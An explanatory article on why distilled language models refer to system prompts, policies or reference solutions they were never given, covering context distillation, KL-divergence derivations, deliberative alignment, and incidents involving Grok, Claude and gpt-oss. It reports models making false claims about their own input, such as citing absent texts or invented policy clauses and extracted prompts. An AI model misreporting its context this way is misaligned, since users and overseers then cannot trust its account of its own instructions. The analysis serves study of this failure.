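# Distilled language models that refer to instructions they were not given

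## What these references look like and how hidden prompts enter training

A language model writes from its context, which is the text it receives for a given exchange. This includes the user's question, any earlier turns and documents, and often instructions from the company running the service. Some models cite text that their context does not contain. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found that their trained model sometimes opened an answer with "Based on the text..." although it had received no text. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, show a model working on a statistics problem. It reaches a result and then writes, "But wait, the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation," although it had been given only the problem. The Daily Dot reported that in 2023 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's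 company xAI, declined to modify malware because the request "goes against OpenAI's use case policy", even though OpenAI is xAI's competitor.

Each of these phrases would have made sense in its original setting. Both research teams trained their model to imitate a copy of itself that had a text or a solution to read. According to The Hindu, the xAI researcher Igor Babuschkin explained that the web is full of ChatGPT outputs and that xAI had accidentally picked some of them up as training data for Grok. Grok fits the pattern more loosely because, by Babuschkin's account, xAI never set out to imitate ChatGPT. It is also unclear from his account whether ChatGPT had a policy in its context when it wrote the refusals that Grok copied.

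### How a prompt ends up in the weights

A system prompt is the set of instructions that a company places before a conversation, and users usually do not see it. It fills part of a limited context window, and the model must process it again for each conversation. Context distillation is a way to keep the prompt's effect without including the prompt. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the outputs or token probabilities of another, the teacher (a token is a word or a piece of one). In context distillation, the teacher receives a hidden prompt that the student does not, but the two may otherwise be the same model.

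The method and its name come from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their hidden prompt was fourteen sample conversations, 4,600 words in all, with an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. Fine-tuning a model on those conversations, that is, continuing its training on them, teaches it to expect more text like the prompt, whereas prompting makes it continue from the prompt. The paper illustrates the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has the list in its context predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list does not start at 64, though it can continue the count once someone else begins it.

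To get the effect of the prompt itself, they trained the student on this loss:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the hidden prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the student. D_KL, the KL divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The loss reaches zero only when the student, without the prompt, predicts X exactly as the original model does with it. The team put the prompt in front of text samples, half generic pretraining data and half Stack Exchange questions with their answers. It ran its largest model over them and stored the fifty most probable next tokens at each position, with their probabilities. Then it trained models of all sizes to reproduce those probabilities. Large distilled models did about as well on toxicity as large prompted ones, but human raters still preferred the prompted version about 53% of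 the time.

In that first version, people who knew nothing about the prompt had written the training text, and the teacher only assigned probabilities to its sentences. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) had the teacher write the answers instead.

Their recipe starts from a raw task input x, such as a film review. A teacher template wraps x in detailed instructions, examples and explanations. A student template adds much less, sometimes nothing. The model completes the teacher's version and produces y, and a function f, the answer extractor, keeps the part of y that the student should learn. The same model then trains to produce f(y) from the student's version of the input. Written out, training maximises

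E over x, and over y drawn from P_teacher( · | T_teacher(x) ), of log P_student( f(y) | T_student(x) )

where T_teacher and T_student are the two templates. (The actual implementation matches token probabilities, because single sampled answers give a noisy signal.) On ten language tasks a student that saw only the bare input scored 9.0 before this training and 34.7 after it, on a measure of word overlap with correct answers. The teacher, with full instructions, scored 43.4. The student needed about one eleventh of the tokens.

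Suppose a pharmacy wants its assistant to avoid giving dosing advice. The teacher's hidden prompt is a policy: "Do not recommend doses of prescription drugs; refer the customer to a pharmacist." A customer asks about doubling up on blood pressure tablets after missing a day, and the teacher writes: "The policy says I can't recommend a dose, so please ask your pharmacist." The training pipeline deletes the policy and trains the student on the question and answer. Training raises the probability that the student assigns to each token of the answer, given only the question and the earlier part of the answer. The pharmacy wanted the student to learn "please ask your pharmacist", but the training objective treats "The policy says" the same way.

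The answer extractor, f, could in principle remove references to the prompt. When Snell and colleagues taught a model to add eight-digit numbers, f discarded the teacher's written working and kept only the sum, which cannot include a remark about instructions. In their experiments with task instructions, f generally returned the teacher's completion unchanged. Distilling a chat assistant's explanations that way trains the student on everything the teacher wrote about its prompt.

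The sentence about the policy was true when the teacher wrote it, but deleting the hidden prompt makes it false for the student. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that accepted a step in a factorisation "since the reference solution says this is the case", and that model did have the solution in its context. Such remarks are common, at least when the hidden prompt is a worked solution. In *VISTA* (2026), the teacher openly acknowledged its reference solution in 63% of responses before the method began to adjust the teacher.

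More recent work often uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher, which is given the hidden prompt, scores each token. Yang and colleagues trained the model in the statistics example this way. The hidden text has also become more varied. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists feedback, the model's own earlier attempts, instructions to be concise, visual cues and solutions chosen by majority vote. A safety policy can also be the hidden text, but most of the research concerns solutions and hints.

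### Four forms

In the plainest form, the model claims to be following instructions, using phrases such as "as instructed", "per my guidelines", or "Following the example...", the last of which Shenfeld and colleagues also saw. The claim need not reveal anything about what the instructions are.

In other statements, the model cites a policy without saying whose it is or where it is written. In a test from Baris's *When a reasoning model uses CoT as a tool*, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b mentions in its reasoning a need to "respect policy", although Baris had given it no system instructions. Grok's refusal was similar but named a company, which is how users noticed that something was wrong.

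A model may also refer to a system prompt, for example by answering as though one had assigned it a role or by printing one when a user asks for it. A developer using gpt-oss on Amazon's Bedrock service got so many odd replies of this sort that he first suspected Amazon of inserting random system prompts. He later concluded that the model had probably made them up (*The Curious Case of Bedrock's GPT Deployment*).

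Finally, a statement can refer to a source, such as "the text above", "the hint" or "the reference solution". Distillation researchers mostly study this form. The source need not be a document. In *SpatialOPSD*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave their teacher summaries of runs in which an agent had used code to measure a scene. A student distilled from this teacher in the standard way then cited tool results to defend wrong answers, though it had no tools.

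These forms overlap, and a single reasoning trace can contain several. They differ in how specific a claim the model makes. "Per my guidelines" could loosely describe habits that a company trained into the model, and may be true in that sense. "The reference solution says 'No'" is a claim about the contents of a particular text. Earlier in the same output, Yang and colleagues' model also relies on such contents when it assumes that a sample has nine prices because, it writes, the reference solution uses nine values.

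### Where the cited text might be

The wording of a reference does not show where the cited text is, or whether it exists. The text may be in the model's context but hidden from the reader, the model may be recalling it from training, or the model may have invented it.

A clear case of hidden text occurred in May 2025, when Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, reported that it told users it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to accept that narrative. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) carries xAI's later statement that an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok had therefore been given an instruction, but its claim that the instruction came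 from its creators is less certain, since xAI said the change broke its own policies.

An earlier incident with Grok was easier to settle. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that say Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. They could find it because xAI left Grok's system prompts open to inspection, according to Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.

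Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus is a good example of recall. A user, Richard Weiss, asked the model for its system message and obtained a long document about its character and values, the "Soul overview". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s Soul* reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, confirmed that it was "based on a real document" used in training. The document was not part of the system prompt, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, notes that the full version, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is more than ten times as long as the published system prompt. The case shows that a model can reproduce a long text about itself that is not in its context, though it does not show that Anthropic used context distillation to teach the model the document.

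Invention is harder to prove, because an outsider can seldom rule out that some matching text existed in training. Inconsistency is one sign of it. *OpenAI OSS Model Policy Contains Directions on Rokos Basilisk* (busssard, 2025) includes a trace in which gpt-oss "quotes" a rule about a thought experiment several times and words it differently each time. That is one anonymous post, and poor recall of a real rule might look much the same. A student model may also mix recall and invention, having learned correctly that a policy on some subject exists and then making up its clauses.

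Only recall and invention produce references to absent text. If the instruction is in the context, the model is citing something it can read, and any fault lies with the instruction or the operator who hid it. Telling these cases apart requires seeing the whole context, which can contain instructions even when the instructions box is empty. For example, OpenAI sets gpt-oss's reasoning effort through a keyword in the system prompt, according to a passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. Baris ran the test at high effort, so the context presumably held at least that keyword, though an effort setting is very different from a content policy.

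### How this differs from factual hallucination

Hallucination is the usual word for false or unsupported statements by a language model. *HalluScan* (2026) defines factual hallucination as a statement that contradicts established knowledge or verifiable facts. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), gives the example of a model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, an error that anyone can correct with an atlas.

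A reference to absent text is a false claim about the model's own input. Checking a phrase such as "the policy says" therefore requires a record of what the context contained, not facts about the world. The most similar error in the literature is faithfulness hallucination, in which the output departs from material that the model did receive. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that reads that the Nile originates in Central Africa and answers that it originates in the mountain ranges of Central Africa. A checker can compare that answer with the passage, but has no passage to use when a model given no text writes "Based on the text...".

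The claim about the input can also be false when the rest of the answer is right. The pharmacy's student gives sound advice when it sends the customer to a pharmacist, and it may even state the pharmacy's real policy correctly. Claude's "Soul overview" was based on a real document, but it was still the wrong answer to a request for the system message.

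## Why imitation teaches a student to cite text it cannot see

The pharmacy's student learns to write "The policy says" by imitating its teacher. The training loss determines how often a perfectly trained student would write the phrase, and the same calculation applies to any hidden prompt, whether a policy or a worked solution.

### The best student is the average teacher

Take a single question x. The hidden prompt c may vary between training examples, for instance because the company has several policies or because a problem has several correct solutions. The teacher sees c and gives the answer y with probability p(y | x, c). The student sees only x, so it has one distribution, q(y | x), with which to imitate the teacher under every prompt. Its expected loss is

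L(q) = E_c D_KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ q(y | x) ) = E_c Σ_y p(y | x, c) log [ p(y | x, c) / q(y | x) ]

Now let p̄(y | x) be the teacher's distribution averaged over hidden prompts, and multiply and divide by it inside the logarithm:

log [ p(y | x, c) / q(y | x) ] = log [ p(y | x, c) / p̄(y | x) ] + log [ p̄(y | x) / q(y | x) ]

The average of log [ p / p̄ ] is by definition the mutual information between y and c given x, which measures how much an answer reveals about the prompt behind it. The expression log [ p̄ / q ] does not contain c, so averaging over prompts just replaces the weight p in front of it with p̄, and the result is another KL divergence. Together:

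L(q) = I(y; c | x) + D_KL( p̄(y | x) ‖ q(y | x) )

The student cannot change the mutual information, because q does not appear in it. The KL term is zero when q = p̄, so the best possible student answers as the teacher does on average. Yang and colleagues prove the same identity for single tokens, with the answer so far added to what the student sees. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) also proves this single-token identity and shows that the averaged distribution is at least as uncertain as the teacher's typically is.

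Often there is only one hidden prompt, as when a company distils a single system prompt. The answer then carries no information about which prompt the teacher had, so the mutual information is zero and p̄ is the teacher's own distribution. A flexible enough student can match it exactly, including the references. The loss compares the probabilities that the two models assign to pieces of text, and it does not depend on whether a sentence about the context is true of the student's own context. A false reference therefore adds nothing to the loss if the student makes it as often as the teacher does, whereas leaving it out increases the loss.

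### A worked example

Suppose the teacher opens 20% of its answers with "Per my guidelines", and the student does so in 0.1% of answers before training. Treat the opening as a yes-or-no event. The student's loss on this event starts at

0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.001) + 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.999) ≈ 0.88

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. It falls to 0.43 when the student uses the phrase in 1% of answers and to zero at 20%, where the ideal student ends up.

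Now suppose that half of the training answers come from the same model without the hidden prompt, and that the model then uses the phrase "Per my guidelines" 0.1% of the time. If nothing in the questions distinguishes the two halves, the ideal student uses the phrase about 10% of the time, the average of 20% and 0.1%. A loss of 0.07 nats remains however long training goes on. This is the mutual information between the phrase's appearance and the prompt's presence. The phrase is a strong sign that the teacher had the prompt, but the student's input doesn't show whether it did.

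The mixture makes the phrase less frequent only if both halves cover the same kinds of questions. If all the questions about medicines came from the half with the prompt, the ideal student would still write "Per my guidelines" in 20% of its answers about medicines.

### The imitation gap

The averaging result predates its use on language models. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved a version of it for agents in simulated environments. They used the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the teacher's behaviour and the student's.

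In one example, an agent faces a row of doors. Door 1 opens with a long code and earns 1 point. One of the other doors earns 2 points and the rest lose 2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always goes straight to the good door. A student that imitates it learns to pick at random among the doors without a code, and with four doors in total it loses two-thirds of a point per attempt on average. An agent without the teacher's knowledge would do best to learn the code, but the teacher never has a reason to enter it.

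Something similar happens with policies. The student would be accurate if it wrote that its context contains no guidelines. A teacher whose context does contain guidelines would be wrong to write this, so the averaged teacher almost never does.

Yang and colleagues go further and treat the mutual information as the mathematical origin of the references themselves. This explanation fits the contents of the hidden text better than the phrases that point to it. Researchers usually put the hidden solution into a fixed template. The teacher's prompt in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), for example, always has the line "Here is a reference solution to this problem", and only the solution below it changes. If the teacher is equally likely to write "the reference solution" whatever the solution contains, the phrase carries no information about c, and the averaging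 does not remove it. The "Based on the text..." that Shenfeld and colleagues saw would fit almost any text. A student can therefore learn such phrases perfectly even if it cannot learn what the text said.

Hossain and colleagues broke down the KL divergence between teacher and student for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. The contents of the reference solution accounted for 29.6% of it, and the block that holds the solution, including its instructions, accounted for 15.4%. The remaining 55.0% came from the template that switches on the model's thinking mode. In the 4B model, the contents' share fell to 17.3%. These figures cover all tokens, and nobody measured references to unseen text separately, but they suggest that much of the difference between teacher and student is the same for every problem, so the student can learn it.

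*PAST* (2026) constructs a case where mutual information is at its maximum but the student learns nothing. The student writes a string of random bits. The teacher knows in advance what the student's last bit will be and puts all its probability on that bit at every position. The mutual information is log 2, the most a single bit can carry. But the last bit is 0 as often as 1, so the averaged teacher gives each value a probability of one half, as the student already does, and training changes nothing. Mutual information is also zero when a student copies every reference from a teacher with one fixed prompt. It is therefore a poor guide to what a student picks up.

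Yang and colleagues also propose that noise in training teaches the student to make these references. Each training step uses one particular solution, so its gradient differs from the average gradient by an amount specific to that solution. These deviations average to zero, but they do not shrink as the student improves. Yang and colleagues argue that the deviations accumulate and drive the student to memorise links between problems and solutions. In their run, references kept increasing for 100 steps, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 and then declined. A student that quickly settled at the teacher's average should have levelled off.

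In their formula, however, a token's share of the deviation depends on the difference between its probability under this solution and its average probability. That difference is zero for a phrase that is equally likely under every solution. Such noise could teach a student that a certain problem goes with the answer "No", but it is hard to see how it would teach the words "the reference solution". Alternatively, the average itself may have moved. Their setup copied the student's weights into the teacher every ten steps, and if it did so in this run, any increase in the student's citations would have carried over to the teacher.

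### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The loss above is forward KL, D_KL(p ‖ q), which weights each possible answer by the teacher's probability, so the loss is high when the student never writes something that the teacher writes. Reverse KL, D_KL(q ‖ p), weights each answer by the student's probability, so the loss is high when the student writes something that the teacher would not. In practice, a student trained with forward KL tends to spread over everything its teacher does, whereas one trained with reverse KL tends to concentrate on what the teacher does most.

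Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, combined reverse KL with on-policy distillation, so the teacher scores answers that the student wrote without the prompt. The loss is

L = E over (x, c), and over y drawn from q( · | x), of (1/|y|) Σ_t D_KL( q( · | x, y_<t) ‖ p( · | x, c, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the answer up to position t. To save computation, they summed over only the 256 tokens that the student considered most probable. One of the prompts they distilled was a system prompt for judging whether posts are offensive or hateful. It raised Llama 3.2 3B from 30.7% accuracy to 69.5% when the model had it in context, and to 83.1% after distillation. Their version of ordinary context distillation, with forward KL on answers that the teacher wrote, reached 83.3%.

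One argument for reverse KL is that forward KL can lead a student with limited capacity to hallucinate, because it spreads the student's probability over everything the teacher might write. On-policy training can still teach the student to refer to a prompt it doesn't have, because the student writes its answers without the prompt but the teacher scores them with it. If the student begins an answer with "Per my guidelines", the teacher scores the phrase as an ordinary opening, and training makes the student more likely to use it.

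Ye and colleagues' prompts contain plenty for a teacher to cite. The prompt for offensive posts includes the instruction to "adhere to the following guidelines". In the maths and game experiments, the teacher receives a list of lessons from earlier problems and an instruction to "explain what part of experience you use". A teacher that follows this instruction will assign a high probability to mentions of the list. Ye and colleagues report accuracy, but not how often their students mention such a list.

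The table continues the worked example, with a teacher that uses the phrase in 20% of its answers.

| How often the student uses the phrase | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | infinite | 0.22 |
| 0.1% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

With one fixed prompt, forward and reverse KL are both lowest when the student uses the phrase 20% of the time, as the teacher does, so a student flexible enough to match the teacher learns that rate under either loss. For a student that cannot match everything, the losses differ. Dropping the phrase entirely adds 0.22 nats under reverse KL, whereas forward KL grows without limit as the student's probability of using the phrase approaches zero.

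With several hidden prompts, even the minimizers of forward and reverse KL differ. Forward KL gives the average of the teacher's distributions. Reverse KL gives their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, so an opening that is very rare under one of the prompts stays rare in the student. In the half-and-half example, the geometric means are √(0.2 × 0.001) ≈ 0.014 for using the phrase and √(0.8 × 0.999) ≈ 0.894 for not using it. After rescaling, the student uses the phrase 1.6% of the time, compared with 10% under forward KL.

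On-policy training also depends on what the student writes. Some versions score only the tokens that the student sampled. Ye and colleagues trained on 6,400 answers (50 steps of 128), and a student that uses the phrase in 0.1% of answers would write it about six times. Scoring 256 candidates at each position makes the opening word easier to learn, since "Per" would usually be among them even when the student chose another word. Training still scores the rest of the phrase only in answers where the student has already written "Per".

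*Steer, Don't Tell* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a student is unlikely to produce these phrases itself. The researchers took 197 maths problems that a trained Qwen3-8B had failed 64 times each. The teacher was the same model, given a short diagnosis of a failed attempt drawn from the reference solution. When the teacher continued the attempts, its text matched a list of phrases typical of hidden information an average of 25.44 times per attempt. This fell to 0.02 when the researchers allowed only tokens to which the student, the model without the diagnosis, gave a probability above 2%. Nearly all of this wording therefore needed at least one token that the student would hardly ever have chosen. Wu and colleagues warn that imitating such a teacher can teach a student to hallucinate a hint, but they counted phrases in text that the teacher guided, not in the output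 of a student trained on it.

### Finishing the sentence

When a student writes "The policy says", the text so far implies only that a policy exists. But a language model generates each token based on all the preceding text, including its own, and the natural continuation of that phrase is a rule.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain the underlying error with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns to predict what the expert does and what happens next. If the model sees the expert open box 1, it can safely predict a prize. When the model chooses for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. By the same calculation, it then predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked, although the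 correct probability is one half. They use the term self-delusion for this error, in which the model treats its own output as evidence about something hidden.

They extend the argument to language models, where the hidden variable can be anything the original writer knew and the model does not. Here it is the prompt c, and a student trained on the teacher's answers predicts the next token as

q(next | x, text so far) = Σ_c P(c | x, text so far) · p(next | x, c, text so far)

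In the half-and-half example, the chance that an answer came from a teacher with the prompt is 50% before the answer begins. After "Per my guidelines" it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.001), or 99.5%, so the student continues almost exactly as a teacher with the prompt would. That inference is correct for the training data, where a teacher that wrote those words nearly always had the prompt, but when the student writes the words itself, they are not evidence that it was given any guidelines.

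The rule the student then states depends on how much the question reveals about the missing prompt. If the pharmacy used a single policy throughout, the student will most likely recall that policy's wording, as far as it has memorised it. If the training data covered many clients with different dosing rules, the student may state a real rule that belongs to another client. If none of the policies covered the subject, it can only invent a clause in the style of a policy. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect self-delusion to do little harm when the model's observations are informative about the hidden variable.

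Once the student has stated the rule, the rule is part of the text and influences everything after it. In one of Ortega and colleagues' simulations, a model imitates an expert on a set of five slot machines without knowing which pays best. A version that treated its own past choices as evidence played the same wrong machine in 19 rounds out of 20. The statistics answer in Yang and colleagues shows a milder form of this effect. Right after its remark about the reference solution, the model writes "Let me re-examine," because an answer from a document it had never seen made it doubt its own arithmetic.

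To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the student act during training while an informed expert shows what it would have done at each point. On-policy distillation works this way. The pipeline includes the hidden prompt or leaves it out before the student writes anything, so when the student produces "Per my guidelines", a teacher without the prompt is as likely to score the rest as a teacher with it. The phrase is then no longer evidence that the prompt is present, and the probability that it is returns from 99.5% to 50%. This helps only if some of the teachers lack the prompt, and in ordinary context distillation all of them have it. Even a teacher without the prompt may finish the sentence, since it too predicts text from what comes before.

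### The signal on a single token

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, describe the same process one token at a time. They consider on-policy self-distillation, where one model π plays both roles. With reverse KL, each token y_t that the student writes receives the reward

u_t = log [ π(y_t | x, c, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

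The reward, u_t, is positive if the hidden text makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. It is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the hidden text, which measures how strongly the two are associated. On competition maths problems, with a solution as the hidden text, Qwen3-4B gave high rewards to words such as "Given", "Assign" and "holds". It penalised "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively", which the model uses when it reconsiders. Forward KL and the other common divergences produce the same split, because for all of them the push on a token's probability increases with u_t.

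In the worked example, "Per my guidelines" receives a reward of ln(0.2 / 0.001) ≈ 5.3 nats at the start of training. The reward shrinks as the student uses the phrase more often and reaches zero at 20%. Shen and colleagues do not discuss references to the hidden text, but these are close to an extreme case of what they describe, since such references make little sense without that text.

u_t is mutual information only if the model without the hidden text already behaves like the model with it, averaged over the possible hidden texts. This condition holds at the end of successful training but not at the beginning. With a single fixed prompt, the mutual information in the decomposition is zero throughout training, while u_t for the phrase starts at 5.3. The pull towards the phrase comes from the KL term, which measures how far the student still is from the averaged teacher.

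Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of on-policy self-distillation in mathematics up to August 2026, use the account to explain why students lose variety in their reasoning. They suggest that it could also predict which hidden texts do the most harm, since the training signal should favour shortcuts more when a text implies the words of the solution more directly, but they note that no study has tested this. They also connect the problem to the imitation gap, and borrow a rule from robotics that hidden information is safe if the student can reconstruct it when it needs it. This rule concerns how well the student reasons. A fixed safety policy would satisfy it, because the student can memorise the policy, but "The policy says" would still misdescribe the student's context.

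### What the derivation does not predict

The loss is an average over the training questions, so it doesn't measure how the student answers other questions. A student that uses the phrase in 20% of its answers about medicines might use it as often in answers about tax law, or never use it there, depending on how the network generalises. Ye and colleagues tested a related kind of transfer by distilling the prompt for offensive posts and then giving the student medical questions. With on-policy training, the student kept its original accuracy and scored about four points higher than with ordinary context distillation, but they did not count references to the absent prompt.

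Real training losses also differ from the formula. Hossain and colleagues describe a standard version of forward KL that caps the contribution of each vocabulary entry. They prove that training lowers the probability of an entry whose contribution exceeds the cap, instead of raising it, and they give figures for a cap of 0.05 nats. In the worked example, the phrase contributes 0.2 × ln 200 ≈ 1.06 nats at the start, so if its opening word carries that whole amount, training with this cap would initially make the phrase less likely. How often the phrase appears also depends on how the operator samples answers. A service that always picks the most probable token would show the phrase in every answer where it ranks first and in none where it ranks second, whatever the average rate.

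Not all existing measurements match the ideal case. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "hint" and "secret information" in a model's messages. The count rose during training when the model had the hidden information, but not meaningfully when the researchers tested it without that information. A student that fully matched its teacher would have shown the same rise, as the student in Yang and colleagues did to some extent. The derivation describes the behaviour that imitation moves a student towards, but a particular training run may stop well short of it.

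## Models trained on safety policies that cite them from memory

In the distillation experiments described so far, references to the hidden prompt were an unwanted side effect, but OpenAI has deliberately trained models to make them. Its method, deliberative alignment, teaches a reasoning model to recall the company's safety policies in its reasoning trace, the text it writes before its answer, and to use them to decide how to respond. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) applied the method to OpenAI's o-series models, including o1.

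### From the policy to the trained model

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The company also has a collection of requests, each labelled with a safety category, and a written specification of how to handle each category. According to *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the OpenAI post that announced the method, the pipeline puts the relevant specification in the system prompt and has the model respond to the request. Because the policy is in its context, the model can cite it as it reasons. Another model with access to the specification then judges the responses and scores them, and the pipeline keeps the good ones. Finally, the pipeline deletes the system prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the reasoning trace and the answer.

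Write x for the request, k for its category, z for the trace and y for the answer. Fine-tuning then maximises

E over (x, k), and over (z, y) drawn from P₀( · | spec(k), x ) and accepted by the judge, of log P_θ( z, y | x )

where P₀ is the original model and P_θ the student. Guan and colleagues call this step context distillation, and it closely follows the recipe of Snell and colleagues. The main differences are the judge and the treatment of the teacher's working, which Snell and colleagues discarded in their addition experiment and which OpenAI wants the student to learn, citations included.

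Reinforcement learning follows. The student responds to further requests, and the judge, which still has the specification, supplies part of the reward.

In an o1 example from OpenAI's post, a user asks how to take payments for a pornographic website without the police being able to trace them. In its reasoning, the model writes "Let's check the policy", and later "based on policy", before concluding that the user is asking for help breaking the law. Its answer is a one-line apology that doesn't mention any policy. OpenAI cut the passage directly after "Let's check the policy", so readers can't see how closely the model quoted the policy.

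Older methods of safety training give a model little to cite. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model does some of the judging, using a list of written principles. The rules affect the labels, but the model being trained learns from the labels alone and has to infer the rules from them. OpenAI presents deliberative alignment as an improvement because it teaches the model both what the specification says and how to apply it.

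Once the pipeline has deleted the system prompt, the only policy text left in the training data is what the teacher quoted or paraphrased in its traces. A filter that removed every sentence containing "the policy" would therefore also remove much of what OpenAI wants the student to learn. The pharmacy's pipeline didn't have this problem because "please ask your pharmacist" was useful without the words before it.

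### What keeps the citations in the trace

Models learn to cite safety policies from memory mostly through fine-tuning. In a forum discussion of deliberative alignment, williawa, who has run experiments with the method, reported that 80–90% of the teacher's unfiltered traces mentioned relevant parts of the specification. A model trained on those traces then mentioned the specification in 80–90% of the cases where it was relevant. These are one commenter's informal figures, but they match the derivation in the previous section.

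The student trains only on traces that the judge accepts, so the judge can push the citation rate higher. Suppose 85% of the teacher's traces cite the policy, and the judge accepts 90% of these but only 30% of the others. Accepted traces that cite the policy then make up 76.5% of the original sample, and accepted traces that don't cite it make up 4.5%, so 94% of the training data cites the policy.

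According to williawa, filtering matters most when the student is tested on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a student trained only on single exchanges and tested in longer conversations might mention the specification in only 50% of relevant cases without filtering, compared with 90% with it. This gap can occur even when the student matches its teacher well on the training data.

The effect of reinforcement learning is harder to predict. BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment* compares this stage to reinforcement learning from human feedback, with an AI in place of the human raters. If that AI rewards good answers, training will preserve citations to the extent that they help the model reach such answers. A misquoted rule that leads to the right answer would earn the same reward as an accurate one. After removing parts of the training to see what each contributed, Guan and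 colleagues concluded that supervising the reasoning gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning on outcomes refines its reasoning about safety.

### How accurately a student can recall a policy

Guan and colleagues report "highly precise specification adherence". OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found that o1 was better at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. These results concern the model's behavior, and it could still misquote the policies often, because a model can refuse the right request while getting a rule's wording wrong or citing a rule from the wrong section.

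The structure of the training data should make the policies easier to recall. The hidden prompt depends on the category of the request, which a capable model can usually infer from the request itself. Each request then corresponds to a single policy, so an ideal student reproduces its teacher's citations exactly instead of averaging over several policies.

This holds only for requests that the categories cover. A model that has learned to begin with "Let's check the policy" may well do so even when no specification addresses the request, in which case it has no policy to recall.

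Even for requests that the categories cover, the student learns the policy only through the teacher's quotations, because the specification is never part of the text that the student must reproduce. The student can therefore only be as accurate as those quotations. If the teacher paraphrased a rule in ten ways, the student may produce any of the ten, or some mixture, and still be recalling a real rule. Changes in wording are therefore weaker evidence that the model invented a rule than they would be for a model that had memorised the specification.

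Outsiders cannot check a recalled policy without the original. *STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the method that needs only about a thousand training examples, notes that earlier studies had not supplied concrete policies for models to refer to. It provides policies for eight safety categories, drawing on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and a set of rules and responses. *STAR-1* sorts each request into one or more categories and has a model reason about it with the matching policy. For example, "How to write a deceptive email to steal banking details?" falls under privacy and personal data. A student trained on this data might cite a rule that no company has issued, but anyone could check it against *STAR-1*'s policies.

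OpenAI's teacher and student start as the same model, but many open versions also use a different model as the teacher. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) gives the policies to a stronger reasoning model and fine-tunes a weaker one on its traces and answers. Larger teachers produced safer responses in the training data. However, a weaker student may have more trouble memorising policies that a strong teacher could read, and it can pick up the phrase "according to the policy" long before it has learned the rules themselves.

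Training can also reward accurate recall directly. In *PA^3*, Roy Dipta, Bis and colleagues (2026) taught assistants to recall a company's business rules in their reasoning, because putting every rule in the prompt is slow and makes the relevant one harder to find. They penalised hallucination and added a reward based on the Jaccard score, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. If two policies apply to a question, a Jaccard score over policies would be 2/3 for a model that recalls both along with an irrelevant one, and 1/2 for a model that recalls just one of the two.

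Their best model scored 16 points above the baseline. It also scored 3 points above models of similar size that had the rules in context, while using 40% fewer words. These scores measure the whole task over sets of policies, so they would not show whether a model misquoted a clause. Still, the result suggests that a model can do about as well recalling the rules as reading them if training checks what it recalls.

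### The case of gpt-oss

OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its o-series models, but in August 2025 it released two models whose traces anyone can read, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used deliberative alignment to teach them to refuse a wide range of requests, resist attempts to bypass their rules, and prioritize some instructions over others. References to policy in their traces therefore probably result from this training, even when an individual reference is wrong.

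OpenAI also decided not to put "any direct optimization pressure" on the traces. Deliberative alignment does fine-tune the model on traces that cite policy, so OpenAI most likely meant that it did not reward or penalise the content of the traces during reinforcement learning. If so, nothing in training after fine-tuning corrected a misremembered rule as long as the answer was acceptable.

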